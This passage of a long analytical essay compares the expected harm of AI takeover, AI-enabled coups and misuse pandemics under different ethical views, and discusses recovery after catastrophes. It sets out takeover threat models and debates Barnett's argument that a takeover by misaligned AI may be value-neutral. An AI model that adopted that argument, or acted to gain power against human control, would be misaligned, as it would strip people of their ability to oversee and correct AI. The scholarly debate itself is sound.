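Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny number of people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He says this means a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. That is correct if "takeover" means only the 37% of cases in which more than 1% die, and if the 8% of cases in the middle kill half of people on average, which gives (0.29 + 0.04) / 0.37 = 89%.

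Greenblatt's definition also includes takeovers that kill hardly anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that such takeovers made up 20 of Levin's 63 percentage points. His expected death share would then be 33 / 57 = 58%, not far from Greenblatt's 50%. Much of the gap may therefore come from how they define a takeover. They would still disagree about the chance of extinction, since outcomes short of extinction account for about half of Greenblatt's expected deaths but only about an eighth of Levin's.

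Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Levin, writing in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, though they don't claim to be certain. Differing definitions also account for some of this gap. Soares finds it plausible that an AI system would save records of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he regards an AI-made imitation of humanity as the AI having killed us. Greenblatt doesn't count digital copying as death if the person would be fine with it after thinking it over.

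### When the death toll changes what to do

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about these figures shouldn't change most people's actions. On typical views, he says, it shouldn't matter much whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people, or whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%. Levin agrees. Christiano says the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and that he also cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation.

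The table tests this by assuming, for illustration, a 5% chance of takeover. It also assumes that a takeover with survivors destroys 95% of the future's value and that extinction destroys all of it.

| Deaths and extinction given takeover | Score counting deaths | Score counting the long-term future |
|---|---|---|
| 25% die, 10% chance of extinction | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| 50% die, 25% chance of extinction (Greenblatt) | 2.5% | 4.8% |
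| 89% die, 78% chance of extinction (Levin) | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| 99% die, 99% chance of extinction (close to Yudkowsky and Soares) | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The longtermist score hardly changes, because w is high whether people survive or not. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) gives one reason to expect this. People who care about humanity's survival now make many of the important decisions, and a takeover would remove that safeguard. The result depends on the 95% figure, which would be too high if AI systems did something worthwhile with the future.

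If only deaths count, takeover's score is proportional to d, so the highest row scores about four times the lowest. That range takes takeover from below the earlier plague, which scored 2%, to well above it. The value of d matters much less if forgone benefits also count, since survivors could lose nearly as much as the dead.

One participant in the discussion of Soares's post argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. If so, telling them that a takeover would almost certainly kill them, when the real chance is about half, could mislead them about what they care about most. Soares replied that people who say this would change their minds if they thought about it more.

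The death toll can also affect which safety work is worth funding. Greenblatt notes that some measures might prevent deaths from failed takeover attempts without stopping an eventual takeover. Better pandemic defences could be one example. Someone who counts only deaths has a good reason to fund such measures, while a longtermist would see little value in them unless they also made takeover or extinction less likely.

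## Whether a future run by misaligned AI would have value

Longtermists can mostly ignore how many people an AI takeover would kill only if they assume that it would destroy nearly all of the future's value. The last comparison assumed a 95% loss. But an AI civilisation might last for billions of years and contain far more minds than humanity ever would. If those minds enjoyed their lives, anyone who values happiness wherever it occurs would have to count them. The loss could then be much smaller, and takeover might no longer rank as the worst risk.

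### An empty universe or an AI civilisation

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that longtermists confuse two different events. If a giant asteroid destroyed all complex life on Earth, nobody would remain to settle other planets, and the whole value of the future would be lost. If AI systems killed or displaced humanity, they would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own, perhaps across many galaxies. Barnett thinks Bostrom's case for putting existential risk ahead of the speed of technological progress applies to the asteroid but not to an AI takeover, because on the total view a happy AI system counts as much as a happy human.

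This matters only if the AI systems would be conscious, and Barnett expects they would be. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived over 500 million years ago. Consciousness therefore seems to have evolved more than once, which suggests it isn't a rare accident. Many scientific theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a sophisticated AI system could process information in the same way.

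An AI system could have odd goals and still have a good life. The usual example of a misaligned AI is one that turns the universe into paperclips. Barnett argues that people get real satisfaction from owning luxury wristwatches, and that a conscious AI might get the same satisfaction from making a paperclip. He also doesn't expect AI goals to be that strange, since developers train AI systems largely on human writing, which is full of human ideas about what is valuable.

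He also doubts that humans would do much better. Few people are utilitarians. Most are happy to breed animals for meat and would rather preserve wild habitats than reduce the suffering of the animals in them. If developers solved alignment, he expects people to spend most of the new wealth on themselves and their families. The number of conscious AI systems would then depend mainly on whether conscious systems were the cheapest way to produce goods, and that would be much the same under human or AI rule.

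Barnett concludes that, on the total view, preventing a takeover could be good or bad and is plausibly close to neutral. He accepts that a utilitarian could consistently oppose takeover by arguing that the AI systems would feel nothing or would suffer. But he says people rarely offer evidence for either claim, and he suspects that many of them really want to preserve the human species for its own sake, which he considers speciesist.

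### Three moral perspectives

Barnett compares what three moral perspectives imply about technical alignment work and about delaying advanced AI.

| Perspective | Alignment work | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, applied to the long-term future | Unclear, plausibly neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI poses any real risk to the species |
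| People alive today | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the chance of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three |

Alignment work does well on both the second and third perspectives because people strongly want to stay alive, so AI systems that shared their preferences would protect them. The two perspectives differ over delay because a long delay would not harm the species but would deprive people alive today of wealth and medicine.

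The one-in-three threshold is less solid than the rest of the table because it comes from Jones's growth model and depends on extra income mattering a lot even to people who are already rich. Without that assumption, only longer lives would justify a risk of roughly that size. Some people doubt that AI would extend lives, and Barnett replies that the hopes and the fears both depend on AI becoming extremely capable. One reader objected that a fairly limited AI system could kill millions or billions of people if governments connected it to their nuclear weapons, without being able to cure anything. Barnett also accepts that a short pause would help people alive today if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that a pause would do so.

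Longtermists normally put takeover further ahead of other dangers than people who count only today's population do. If Barnett is right, this reverses. The case against takeover is then strongest for those who care about living people, who could lose their lives or their share of the benefits, and weakest for an impartial longtermist. The earlier 5% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity still scores 2.5% when we count deaths, but its longtermist score could be anywhere from zero to 5%, depending on what the AI systems do with the galaxies afterwards.

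Barnett worries less about harm to living people than this example suggests. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he expects misaligned AI systems to join society and campaign for legal rights, and thinks a surprise overthrow of governments is less likely. Greenblatt would still call it a takeover if AI systems gained most of the world's power legally, for example by acquiring property rights and becoming extremely rich. Such a takeover might kill hardly anyone, and people might share in the new wealth. Someone who agreed with Barnett about how AI would gain power and about the value of AI lives would rank takeover low on every measure except whether humans stay in control.

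### Value that people create deliberately

Greenblatt thinks Barnett's argument overlooks where most of the value would come from. On the total view, the best use of a galaxy is to fill it with minds that have extremely good lives. Minds that exist only to run factories, or a few very rich consumers, would produce far less happiness from the same resources. He therefore expects nearly all the value of the future to come from people who set out to create it. What matters is who is more likely to do so, and he gives several reasons to expect more of them if humans stay in control:

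- Some people already want to do as much good as possible and care how many lives they improve. Very rich people also give away a large share of their wealth to causes they describe as altruistic.
- People will have a long time to think, with help from advisers much smarter than they are, and he expects more of them to reach such views.
- People who don't care about the total amount of good mostly won't want distant galaxies. Suppose 90% of people compete for status and 10% want to create good lives. The 90% might bid up the price of land on Earth or the prettiest stars, leaving the 10% to buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply.

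Barnett replied that selfishness can produce just as much happiness, because an AI system giving itself an intensely pleasant experience counts as much as giving the same experience to someone else. He added that human control might lead to ten billion very rich people instead of a vast population of poorer AI systems, and that the total view would prefer the larger population. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings have no reason to create many others, so they waste most of the possible value. He also thought that current training methods would probably give AI systems goals about results in the world rather than about their own experiences.

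This part of the dispute depends on how much of their resources AI systems would devote to creating good lives. For illustration, suppose a human-run future devotes 10% of its resources to that purpose, and that each unit used this way produces 100 times as much value as a unit used for anything else. The human-run future is then worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9. If an AI-run future devotes nothing to good lives, it is worth 1, so a takeover destroys 91% of the value. If the AI systems devote 5%, their future is worth 5.95, a loss of 45%. If they devote 20%, their future is worth almost twice as much as the human one.

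### What human values have going for them

Barnett thinks AI systems could easily be as utilitarian as humans, since humans are not very utilitarian. One commenter replied with a simple model. It assumes there are a million possible sets of values that a being could have using roughly human moral ideas, one of which is yours. Humans hold 1,000 of these sets, including yours, and give each equal weight. AI systems hold some other number of sets, S, picked at random from the million. The chance that yours is among them is S in a million, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/S. On average, your values therefore get a weight of one in a million under AI control, compared with one in 1,000 under human control.

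The model gives people a reason to be wary of drawing a new set of values at random when the present set already includes their own. Barnett objected that the same thing happens when one human generation replaces another. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 or 1,000 years ago, and children's values may differ a lot from their parents'. The commenter agreed that this was worrying, but expected future humans to share much more with us than AI systems would. People probably become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and sympathise with others, and AI systems may have none of these traits.

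The way AI is trained gives a specific reason to doubt that it would have feelings. An animal has to learn with the same brain it uses to act, and pain and pleasure may be how it does so. When developers train a neural network, an outside procedure scores each attempt and adjusts the network's internal numbers, and the network doesn't receive the score as something it could experience. The commenter gave about a 20% chance that feelings evolved to solve a problem of this kind, which AI doesn't have, and called the number made up.

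Greenblatt also rejects the idea that his side is simply partial to humans. He thinks people on his side would be considerably more willing to accept aliens than AI systems, whose behavior worries them. He adds that their pessimism about that behavior is probably partly mistaken. So an impartial person can oppose AI takeover, but the case depends on a forecast about AI values that nobody can make with much confidence.

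### Goals that don't involve welfare

Misaligned AI systems might not care about anyone's experiences, including their own. An AI system could pursue a goal effectively while feeling nothing, and it might replace any conscious systems with unconscious ones that did the work better. Soares says he would be happy with a future full of strange artificial minds having their own kind of fun. He opposes AI takeover because he expects the AI systems to create a bleak universe without fun or wonder, so his disagreement with Barnett is mostly about facts.

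Relatedly, Christiano thinks an AI system that wanted a certain kind of object to exist probably wouldn't produce a morally significant amount of happiness, even if the objects happened to be conscious and happy, because nobody would be trying to increase it. Barnett's conscious paperclip makers might enjoy their work, but an AI system that cared only about paperclips would have no reason to add a worker once a machine could do the job.

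In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman complained that people who work on AI alignment, including himself, hadn't thought enough about whether an aligned future would be better by their own values. Greenblatt replied with rough numbers, which he called "incredibly unconfident". He thought human control would lose about a third of the value of a future he controlled himself, and he seemed to mean that AI control would keep only about a ninth of it. On that reading, an AI-run future is worth one-sixth of a human-run one, so w for takeover is about 0.83. These figures leave out the value of trade with other civilisations. Greenblatt still thought AI control would be considerably better than nobody ever using the distant galaxies.

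Another participant in Neyman's discussion guessed that a future controlled by AI would have negative value, partly because he gives extra weight to suffering. He thought an AI system might find workers who feel pain easier to direct and have no reason to spare them. He also worried that it would harm other civilisations by making threats or manipulating weaker AI systems. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect extreme harm. He thought suffering caused as a side effect would be much less intense than the happiness someone could produce on purpose.

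The universe might not stay empty after an asteroid killed everyone on Earth. If aliens with good lives would eventually reach the galaxies that humans left unused, AI systems that got there first would displace them. For this reason, Greenblatt thinks a takeover is probably somewhat worse than having no spacefaring civilisation from Earth. On this view, takeover should rank above an equally likely engineered virus that kills everyone, which is the opposite of what the asteroid comparison suggests.

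### Keeping the choice open

Even if a future run by humans and one run by misaligned AI look equally good today, there is a reason to keep humans in charge. People could later decide that AI systems would make better use of the universe and hand over control, whereas AI systems that had seized power would be unlikely to give it back.

For illustration, suppose a human-run future is worth 1, and an AI-run future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. A takeover now would be worth 1 on average, the same as a human-run future. If people instead kept control, found out which was true and always chose the better future, they would get 1 half the time and 2 the other half. That averages 1.5, so a takeover now would lose a third of the value. If people chose AI rule only half the time when it was better, they would get 1.25 on average, and the takeover would lose a fifth.

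Barnett doubts that this option is worth much, because it relies on humans choosing well, and he sees nothing special about the values of the human species. He also thinks delay isn't a neutral way to keep options open, because everyone alive now will die and be replaced by people with different values unless advanced AI lets the present generation live much longer. This is a good objection to waiting for centuries, but a much weaker one to a few years of extra caution. Greenblatt estimates that a one-year delay loses only about one part in ten billion of the resources humanity could eventually reach, so on a purely longtermist view only the indirect effects of delay matter, and he thinks these currently favour delay.

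Greenblatt also points out that Barnett's views seem to support a different policy. If humans would waste the universe on private consumption, and a random misaligned AI would do no better, then the best plan would be to build an AI successor carefully and persuade people to give it most of humanity's resources. That plan requires people to be in control when they choose.

In a 2018 post, Christiano asked which AI systems would make good successors. He separated two questions that people often confuse, whether an AI system can suffer or benefit, which would give us reasons to treat it well, and whether we should be happy for it to run the future according to its own preferences. An AI system could deserve kind treatment and still run the future terribly. He thought people are too quick to compare AI systems to children, whom we raise and then trust with the world. He found it just as realistic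 to compare them to companies, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space to do something like maximise its profits.

*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* discusses the limits of comparing AI systems to children and to companies. Children share our biology and develop in familiar ways, while AI systems can change quickly and copy themselves. Companies don't have experiences, so thinking of AI systems as companies might lead people to ignore AI suffering.

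Christiano thought that some misaligned AI systems might be good successors, and gave a deliberately far-fetched example. Researchers would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, and watch how it behaved. They would hand over the real world only if the simulated people would do the same for a civilisation in their position. If many civilisations followed this rule, each would have some chance of a future even if it failed to solve alignment. The simulated people would also be safer than we are in some ways, since they would live on computers and could think as fast as any AI they built.

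The test would be hard to run. The simulated people might realise that somebody was watching and pretend to be generous, and commenters doubted that anyone could predict an alien society's choices without simulating it in full. Evolving a civilisation could also involve a huge amount of suffering. Christiano described the scheme to show that a good successor needn't share our exact goals, and that working out what makes a successor good might be easier than alignment. He wasn't recommending that anyone carry it out.

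He preferred aligned AI even if developers knew how to build a misaligned system that would probably be a good successor, because aligned AI would give people more time to think before doing anything irreversible. He saw such a successor as a plausible fallback if alignment proved too hard. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further and argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that change their values through philosophical reflection. But he wants this to happen only after developers have aligned and thoroughly tested those systems, so his enthusiasm for AI rule is compatible with wanting to prevent an AI takeover.

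### How the ranking changes

Whether a longtermist ranks takeover or power concentration first can depend on the value of an AI-run future. The table gives each a 5% chance, keeps w at 0.5 for the coup, as before, and varies w for takeover. All the figures are illustrative.

| View of an AI-run future | w for takeover | Takeover score | Coup score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems spend almost nothing on creating good lives | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
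| An AI-run future is half as good as a human-run one | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| There is a 70% chance that AI systems are conscious, and if so their future is as good as ours | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.025 |

Lowering w from 1 to 0.3 cuts takeover's score from nearly twice the coup's to three-fifths of it. Takeover would then have to be about 1.7 times as likely as the coup to match it, though it would still score 15 times as high as the earlier plague. A misuse attack that killed every human would keep a w of 1 if nobody else ever used the galaxies, so a 1.5% chance of such an attack would count for as much as the 5% chance of takeover.

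The coup overtakes takeover only if Barnett's argument applies less well to a human dictator. An empire of conscious AI workers might satisfy many wants, whoever ruled it. If a permanent dictatorship and an AI takeover would each destroy 30% of the future's value, takeover would stay ahead, because only 62.5% of coups become permanent in the illustration and the coup's w would be 0.625 × 0.3 = 0.19. For the coup to overtake a takeover with a w of 0.3, a permanent dictatorship would have to destroy more than 48% of the value.

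A longtermist who ranks the coup first therefore needs to explain why a future run by a human dictator would be much worse than one run by misaligned AI systems. One possible reason is Davidson's argument that humans are more likely to be cruel or vengeful. Another is that AI systems might create many more minds than a dictator who cared only about his own comfort. But if those systems felt nothing, the dictator would probably do less damage.

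## Whether civilisation recovers from a catastrophe with survivors

Longtermists rank a plague that kills a tenth of humanity far below AI takeover because they expect the survivors to rebuild. In the illustrations so far, such a plague destroys only 0.5% of the future's value. If the figure were 10%, the plague would count for twenty times as much, and a 20% chance of it would score almost as high as a 5% chance of the illustrative coup.

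Few people have studied whether survivors would rebuild. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for the subject, and Rodriguez, then a researcher at 80,000 Hours, may have spent more time on it than anyone else. Haydn Belfield's chapter on collapse, recovery and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse* is one of the few academic treatments.

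### Would the survivors die out?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez (2020) considered three catastrophes and judged how likely humanity would be to die out within about a generation.

| People killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of dying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, for example in a pandemic | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
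| 90%, for example in a nuclear war | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99%, for example in a war with nuclear and biological weapons | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | "Fairly unlikely" |

She doubts that civilisation would collapse even if half of humanity died, because the four billion survivors could probably keep food, water and power running somewhere. If it did collapse, people would fight over the food left in shops and warehouses. She expects those supplies to keep the remaining survivors alive for one to ten years, which would give them time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. One to two billion people are subsistence farmers and already know how to grow their own food.

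Many people in history failed to learn survival skills in time. The Franklin Expedition's hundred or so explorers died in the Arctic, where the local Inuit lived comfortably. Rodriguez replies that today's survivors would have books. She checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that several doomed expeditions had lacked, and found nearly all of it.

A nuclear winter would make farming impossible in much of the world for up to ten years. But people could probably still grow food in places such as New Zealand, because models of a war between the United States and Russia suggest that temperatures would fall by only 5 to 10°C in the Southern Hemisphere, compared with 10 to 30°C in the Northern.

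Rodriguez mainly argues that survivors would live in many separate groups, and that one group of a few hundred people could repopulate the Earth. Suppose the 800,000 survivors in her worst case formed 80 groups of 10,000. If each group had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of all 80 dying out would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about one in 4,600. If each had a 99% chance, it would be 45%, but she considers 99% too pessimistic. She thinks the number of survivors would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than not.

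This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which Rodriguez acknowledges is not quite true. If a single problem, such as a lingering virus, had a 5% chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. She also worries about a disaster that leaves only one region habitable, because one drought or war could then kill everyone.

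She calls her work a first step and spent only an hour or two on some parts of it. Even so, a plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be far milder than her mildest case, so the chance that the survivors simply die out adds almost nothing to the plague's w. But she deliberately left out second catastrophes, permanent stagnation and permanent dystopia, which could add much more.

### What past disasters show

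The Black Death killed between a quarter and three-fifths of Europeans in the fourteenth century, proportionally the largest loss of population in European history. It did not end European civilisation or ruin its future. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, cite evidence that ordinary people became better off afterwards because each survivor had more land and tools to work with, although historians disagree about the size of the gains.

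The comparison has limits. Most medieval Europeans lived near the people who grew their food, while modern cities depend on supplies from all over the world. Medieval couples who had more land could afford more children, and the population recovered over the next two centuries or so. People in rich countries today tend to have fewer children.

Earlier collapses were also regional. According to Sabin Roman's *Theories and Models*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a society's rapid loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Many societies have collapsed in that sense while their neighbours carried on. Rodriguez uses the word only for a simultaneous failure of nearly all the world's food, water, power and government systems that lasts more than six months, which has never happened. The record would also look reassuring even if humanity had survived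 by luck, because nobody would be left to study a case in which it died out.

### Rebuilding without coal

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, although it might take centuries. His main worry is fossil fuel depletion, because Britain industrialised with coal that was easy to dig up, and people have already burned much of the easily accessible coal. The EA Forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* describes fossil fuels as a one-time endowment, so a second industrial revolution couldn't follow the path of the first. MacAskill (2022) knew of only one other detailed treatment of recovery, an essay by Lewis Dartnell, who concluded that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be difficult.

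Recovery may be possible even if it is difficult. Survivors could make charcoal from wood and build water wheels and windmills, and they would have scrap metal, machines to copy and libraries full of instructions. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world soon after the last ice age, so survivors would probably do it again if they had to. But the industrial revolution happened only once, and nobody knows whether it was likely or a lucky accident.

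Delay alone would matter very little to a longtermist, as Bostrom argued, since 10,000 years is only 0.001% of a billion years. The danger is that something kills the survivors before they rebuild. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and two colleagues estimated, from how long the genus Homo has survived, that the chance of natural disasters wiping us out in any year is probably less than one in 870,000. At that rate, the chance of extinction would be about 1% over 10,000 years and 11% over 100,000 years.

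A civilisation that rebuilt would have to face its most dangerous inventions again. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining the level of technology at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that we now have a 10% chance of destroying ourselves before we become permanently safe, and that a rebuilt civilisation would have a 20% chance because it would start the dangerous period from the beginning. The chance of a good future would fall from 90% to 80%, so w would be 11% even if rebuilding were certain. w could be lower if people who remembered the disaster were more careful.

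These losses occur only if civilisation collapses first. If the illustrative plague had a 1% chance of causing a collapse, and a collapse destroyed 20% of the future's value on average, that risk would add only 0.2% to the plague's w.

### Would the population grow back?

Even if civilisation stayed intact, the population might remain smaller than it would have been. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models of how many children people have:

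- In the first, families follow social norms about how many children to have. If those norms stayed the same, a plague that killed a tenth of humanity would leave every later generation a tenth smaller, and w would be 10%.
- The second is the Barro-Becker model, a standard economic model. After a plague, workers are scarce and wages rise. Parents can afford more children, but time away from work costs them more, so they might have fewer. With the values that Alexandrie and Eden use, the population partly recovers if the plague kills less than about 13% of people, and the long-term loss is proportionally larger than the initial one if it kills more. They warn readers not to conclude much from these figures.
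- In the third, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more resources each, so they have more children until the population returns to its old size.

Destroying buildings and machines along with people can make recovery less likely. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of its factories and cities, each survivor would have the same amount of equipment as before. Wages wouldn't change, so neither economic conditions nor social norms would lead people to have larger families, and the population would stay at half its former size. In the Malthusian model the population could still recover, but Alexandrie points out that it wouldn't if the war also permanently destroyed half of the natural resources.

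Most economists think the Malthusian model fits modern families badly. But it might still describe most of the people who will ever live, because the largest futures are those in which the population grows until resources run out. Alexandrie and Eden mention this reply to their argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that norms keep humanity small, with 100 billion future lives, and a 10% chance that it expands to the limit of its resources, with 100 trillion. The plague would then reduce the expected number of future lives by 9 billion, out of 10.1 trillion, so w would be about 0.09%. If the chance of the larger future were only 1%, w would be 0.9%.

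The first model gives 10% only if norms about family size stay fixed for as long as humanity lasts. Those norms have changed enormously in the last century, so w is probably much lower. But if the population shrinks, as in Geruso and Spears's calculation, losing a tenth of one generation would matter far more.

### What survivors might do to each other

A plague could also make a second disaster more likely. Governments might blame each other for the outbreak, and the AI tools that helped to design the virus would still exist. Hospitals would be short of staff, and the world would be less able to cope with a nuclear war that started in the confusion.

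Frightened people might accept a government they would otherwise resist. In 1933, the German government used a fire at the Reichstag to suspend civil liberties, and the decree remained in force until the Nazi regime fell. Most democracies lifted their COVID-19 restrictions within a few years, but the case for permanent surveillance would be stronger after an engineered virus had killed 800 million people, especially if anyone with a computer could design another. If the plague raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one percentage point, and that dictatorship destroyed 80% of the future's value, this alone would add 0.8 percentage points to w.

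A damaged society might also pass worse values on to its AI systems. Fear and suspicion normally fade over a generation or two, but they could last if people chose the goals of very powerful AI systems during that time. A plague in the next few decades could therefore affect the long-term future far more than the same plague would have in the fourteenth century.

The effect might be good instead. Sociologists have found that people usually cooperate after disasters and that looting is less common than most people think. Rodriguez doubts this would hold if survivors expected no outside help and were running out of food, but most survivors of the illustrative plague wouldn't be in that position.

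### Caution or a race

If terrorists used AI to cause a plague, governments would probably change how they treated AI. They might require safeguards, restrict access to the most capable systems and slow down development until they understood the dangers. Or they might conclude that they needed better AI than their enemies as soon as possible.

After a new weapon has been used in war, governments have sometimes agreed to restrict it and sometimes raced to build it. After the gas attacks of the First World War, many countries agreed in 1925 not to use chemical weapons. After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union hurried to build its own. One difference is that the atomic bomb had helped to win a war, so other governments had more reason to want it. A plague that killed people everywhere would give governments little reason to want biological weapons, but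 AI would still be useful for defence, medicine and making money after an AI catastrophe.

Suppose, for illustration, that without the plague there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover that destroys all of the future's value. If the plague led to safeguards that cut this chance to 8%, the expected value of the future would rise by 2.2%. If it started a race that raised the chance to 12%, the expected value would fall by 2.2%. Either effect would be more than four times as large as the 0.5% assumed so far. A longtermist who was confident that people would respond cautiously could even give the plague a negative w.

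That would not be a good reason to let a plague happen, because the 800 million deaths would be certain and the effect on AI policy would be a guess. The safeguards might also protect against the wrong thing. Rules that stopped chatbots from giving advice about viruses would do little to prevent AI systems from seizing power, and rules that gave a few companies or government agencies sole control of the best AI systems could make a coup easier.

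### From 0.1% to 10%

For each route, w is the chance of a permanent loss multiplied by its size. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* measures catastrophes in a similar way, in "units of extinction". The table shows this calculation for the plague that kills a tenth of humanity. The figures are illustrative, and each route covers only losses that the plague causes.

| Route to permanent loss | Share of value lost | Chance, low estimate | Chance, high estimate | w, low | w, high |
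|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second catastrophe ends civilisation | 100% | 0.02% | 2% | 0.02% | 2% |
| Emergency rule becomes a permanent dictatorship | 80% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.04% | 4% |
| Worse values become fixed | 20% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.02% | 2% |
| The population stays a tenth smaller | 10% | 0.2% | 20% | 0.02% | 2% |
| Total | | | | 0.1% | 10% |

The high estimates look pessimistic but are hard to disprove. Nobody can tell from experience whether a plague would lead to a permanent dictatorship one time in 20 or one time in 2,000, because that would require observing the aftermath of hundreds of similar plagues over a very long time. Arguments about how people would behave can make one figure seem more sensible than another, but they rarely rule out a number a hundred times larger.

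Published estimates don't narrow the range much. Rodriguez gives good reasons to think that very few catastrophes with survivors would lead directly to extinction, but she left out most of the routes in the table. Ord's figures for nuclear war, 5% for a full-scale war this century and 0.1% for permanent ruin, imply a w of about 2%, but both are judgements, and they concern a war that would probably kill far more than a tenth of humanity. Informal estimates by other researchers, mostly for collapses much worse than the illustrative plague, run from well under 1% to about 10%. For a plague that leaves nine people in ten alive, the lower half of the range seems more likely, because most of these dangers grow as more people die.

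The uncertainty matters less to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing misuse. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, an EA Forum post about a later version of Alexandrie and Eden's paper, includes the objection that pandemic preparedness makes mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics less likely together. Suppose that misuse has a 20% chance of causing the illustrative plague and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and that better defences would halve both. The benefit would be 0.06% of the future's value if the plague's w were 0.1%, and 1.05% if it were 10%. The hundredfold uncertainty about w becomes a 17.5-fold uncertainty about the value of the defences.

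## The same probabilities under each valuation

If two people agree on the probability and effects of each catastrophe, any difference between their rankings must come from what they count as a loss. The table gives each source of risk a probability, a death share d and a future share w, and multiplies the probability by each share to get two scores. All the figures are illustrative assumptions.

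| Source of risk | Probability | d | w | Score counting deaths | Score counting the long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse that causes a pandemic | 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| AI takeover | 5% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| Coup using AI | 5% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.025 |

The takeover's d matches Greenblatt's estimate, and its w allows for AI systems making some worthwhile use of the future. The pandemic's w lies between the low and high estimates for a plague with survivors, 0.1% and 10%. A coup with a d of 0.01 would kill 80 million people, which is high, but a lower d would only move it further down the ranking by deaths. Accidents and social breakdown are missing because no single d or w would fit events that range from a blackout to the collapse of civilisation.

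Takeover ranks first on both measures, but the pandemic and the coup swap second and third place. The pandemic scores ten times as high as the coup if we count deaths, but only one twenty-fifth as high if we count the long-term future. A longtermist and someone who counts only deaths would therefore agree that takeover is the worst danger but disagree about where to spend the next part of their budget.

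Forgone benefits can change whether the pandemic or the coup ranks second, even for someone who counts only people alive today. On the earlier assumption that people would live 1,400 more years if AI went well and 40 otherwise, each person loses an average of 70 years in the pandemic and 1,380 in the takeover. Multiplied by their probabilities, these losses come to 7 and 69 years. The coup's expected loss is only 0.7 years if the new ruler shares the longer lives with everyone, but 34 years if he withholds them from half of the survivors. It exceeds the pandemic's once he withholds them from more than about 9% of survivors. So two people who don't care about future generations can still disagree about which risk ranks second because they have different expectations of how a dictator would behave.

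### How likely misuse would have to be

Misuse ranks above takeover when its probability multiplied by its loss is larger:

p(misuse) × L(misuse) > p(takeover) × L(takeover)

Dividing both sides by p(takeover) × L(misuse) gives:

p(misuse) / p(takeover) > L(takeover) / L(misuse)

The right-hand side is how many times likelier than takeover misuse must be to rank first. It depends on the measure:

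- Counting deaths, it is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10.
- Counting deaths and forgone benefits, it is 1,380 / 70, or about 20.
- Counting the long-term future, it is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90.

In the table, misuse is only twice as likely as takeover, so takeover ranks higher on every measure. If misuse were more than 90 times as likely, it would rank higher on every measure. The ranking depends on ethics only when misuse is between 10 and 90 times as likely. For example, someone might put misuse at 10% and takeover at 0.5%, making misuse 20 times as likely. They should rank misuse first if they count deaths (0.005 against 0.0025), but takeover first if they count the long-term future (0.0045 against 0.001).

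If the probability of takeover is 5%, misuse would need a probability of 50% to rank first by deaths, or about 99% if forgone benefits are also counted. Ranked by harm to the long-term future, it would need a probability of 450%, which is impossible. A longtermist who accepts these loss estimates can rank misuse first only if they think the probability of takeover is below about 1.1%.

Takeover's lead over the coup is much less secure. A coup would have to be 50 times as likely as takeover to rank above it on deaths, but only 1.8 times as likely to rank above it on the long-term future. If the coup's probability were 10% instead of 5%, a longtermist should rank it first (0.05, against 0.045 for takeover), while someone counting deaths should still rank it last. The top-ranked risk can therefore depend on one's ethics after quite a small change in the estimates, but the dispute would be over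 power concentration, not misuse.

### Changing the losses

The thresholds depend on d and w, and researchers disagree widely about both. The table shows how many times more likely misuse must be than takeover to rank above it when one loss changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Deaths | Deaths and forgone benefits | Long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| The pandemic's w is 0.1 instead of 0.01 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
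| The takeover's d is 0.05 instead of 0.5 | 1 | 19 | 90 |
| The takeover's w is 0.3 instead of 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

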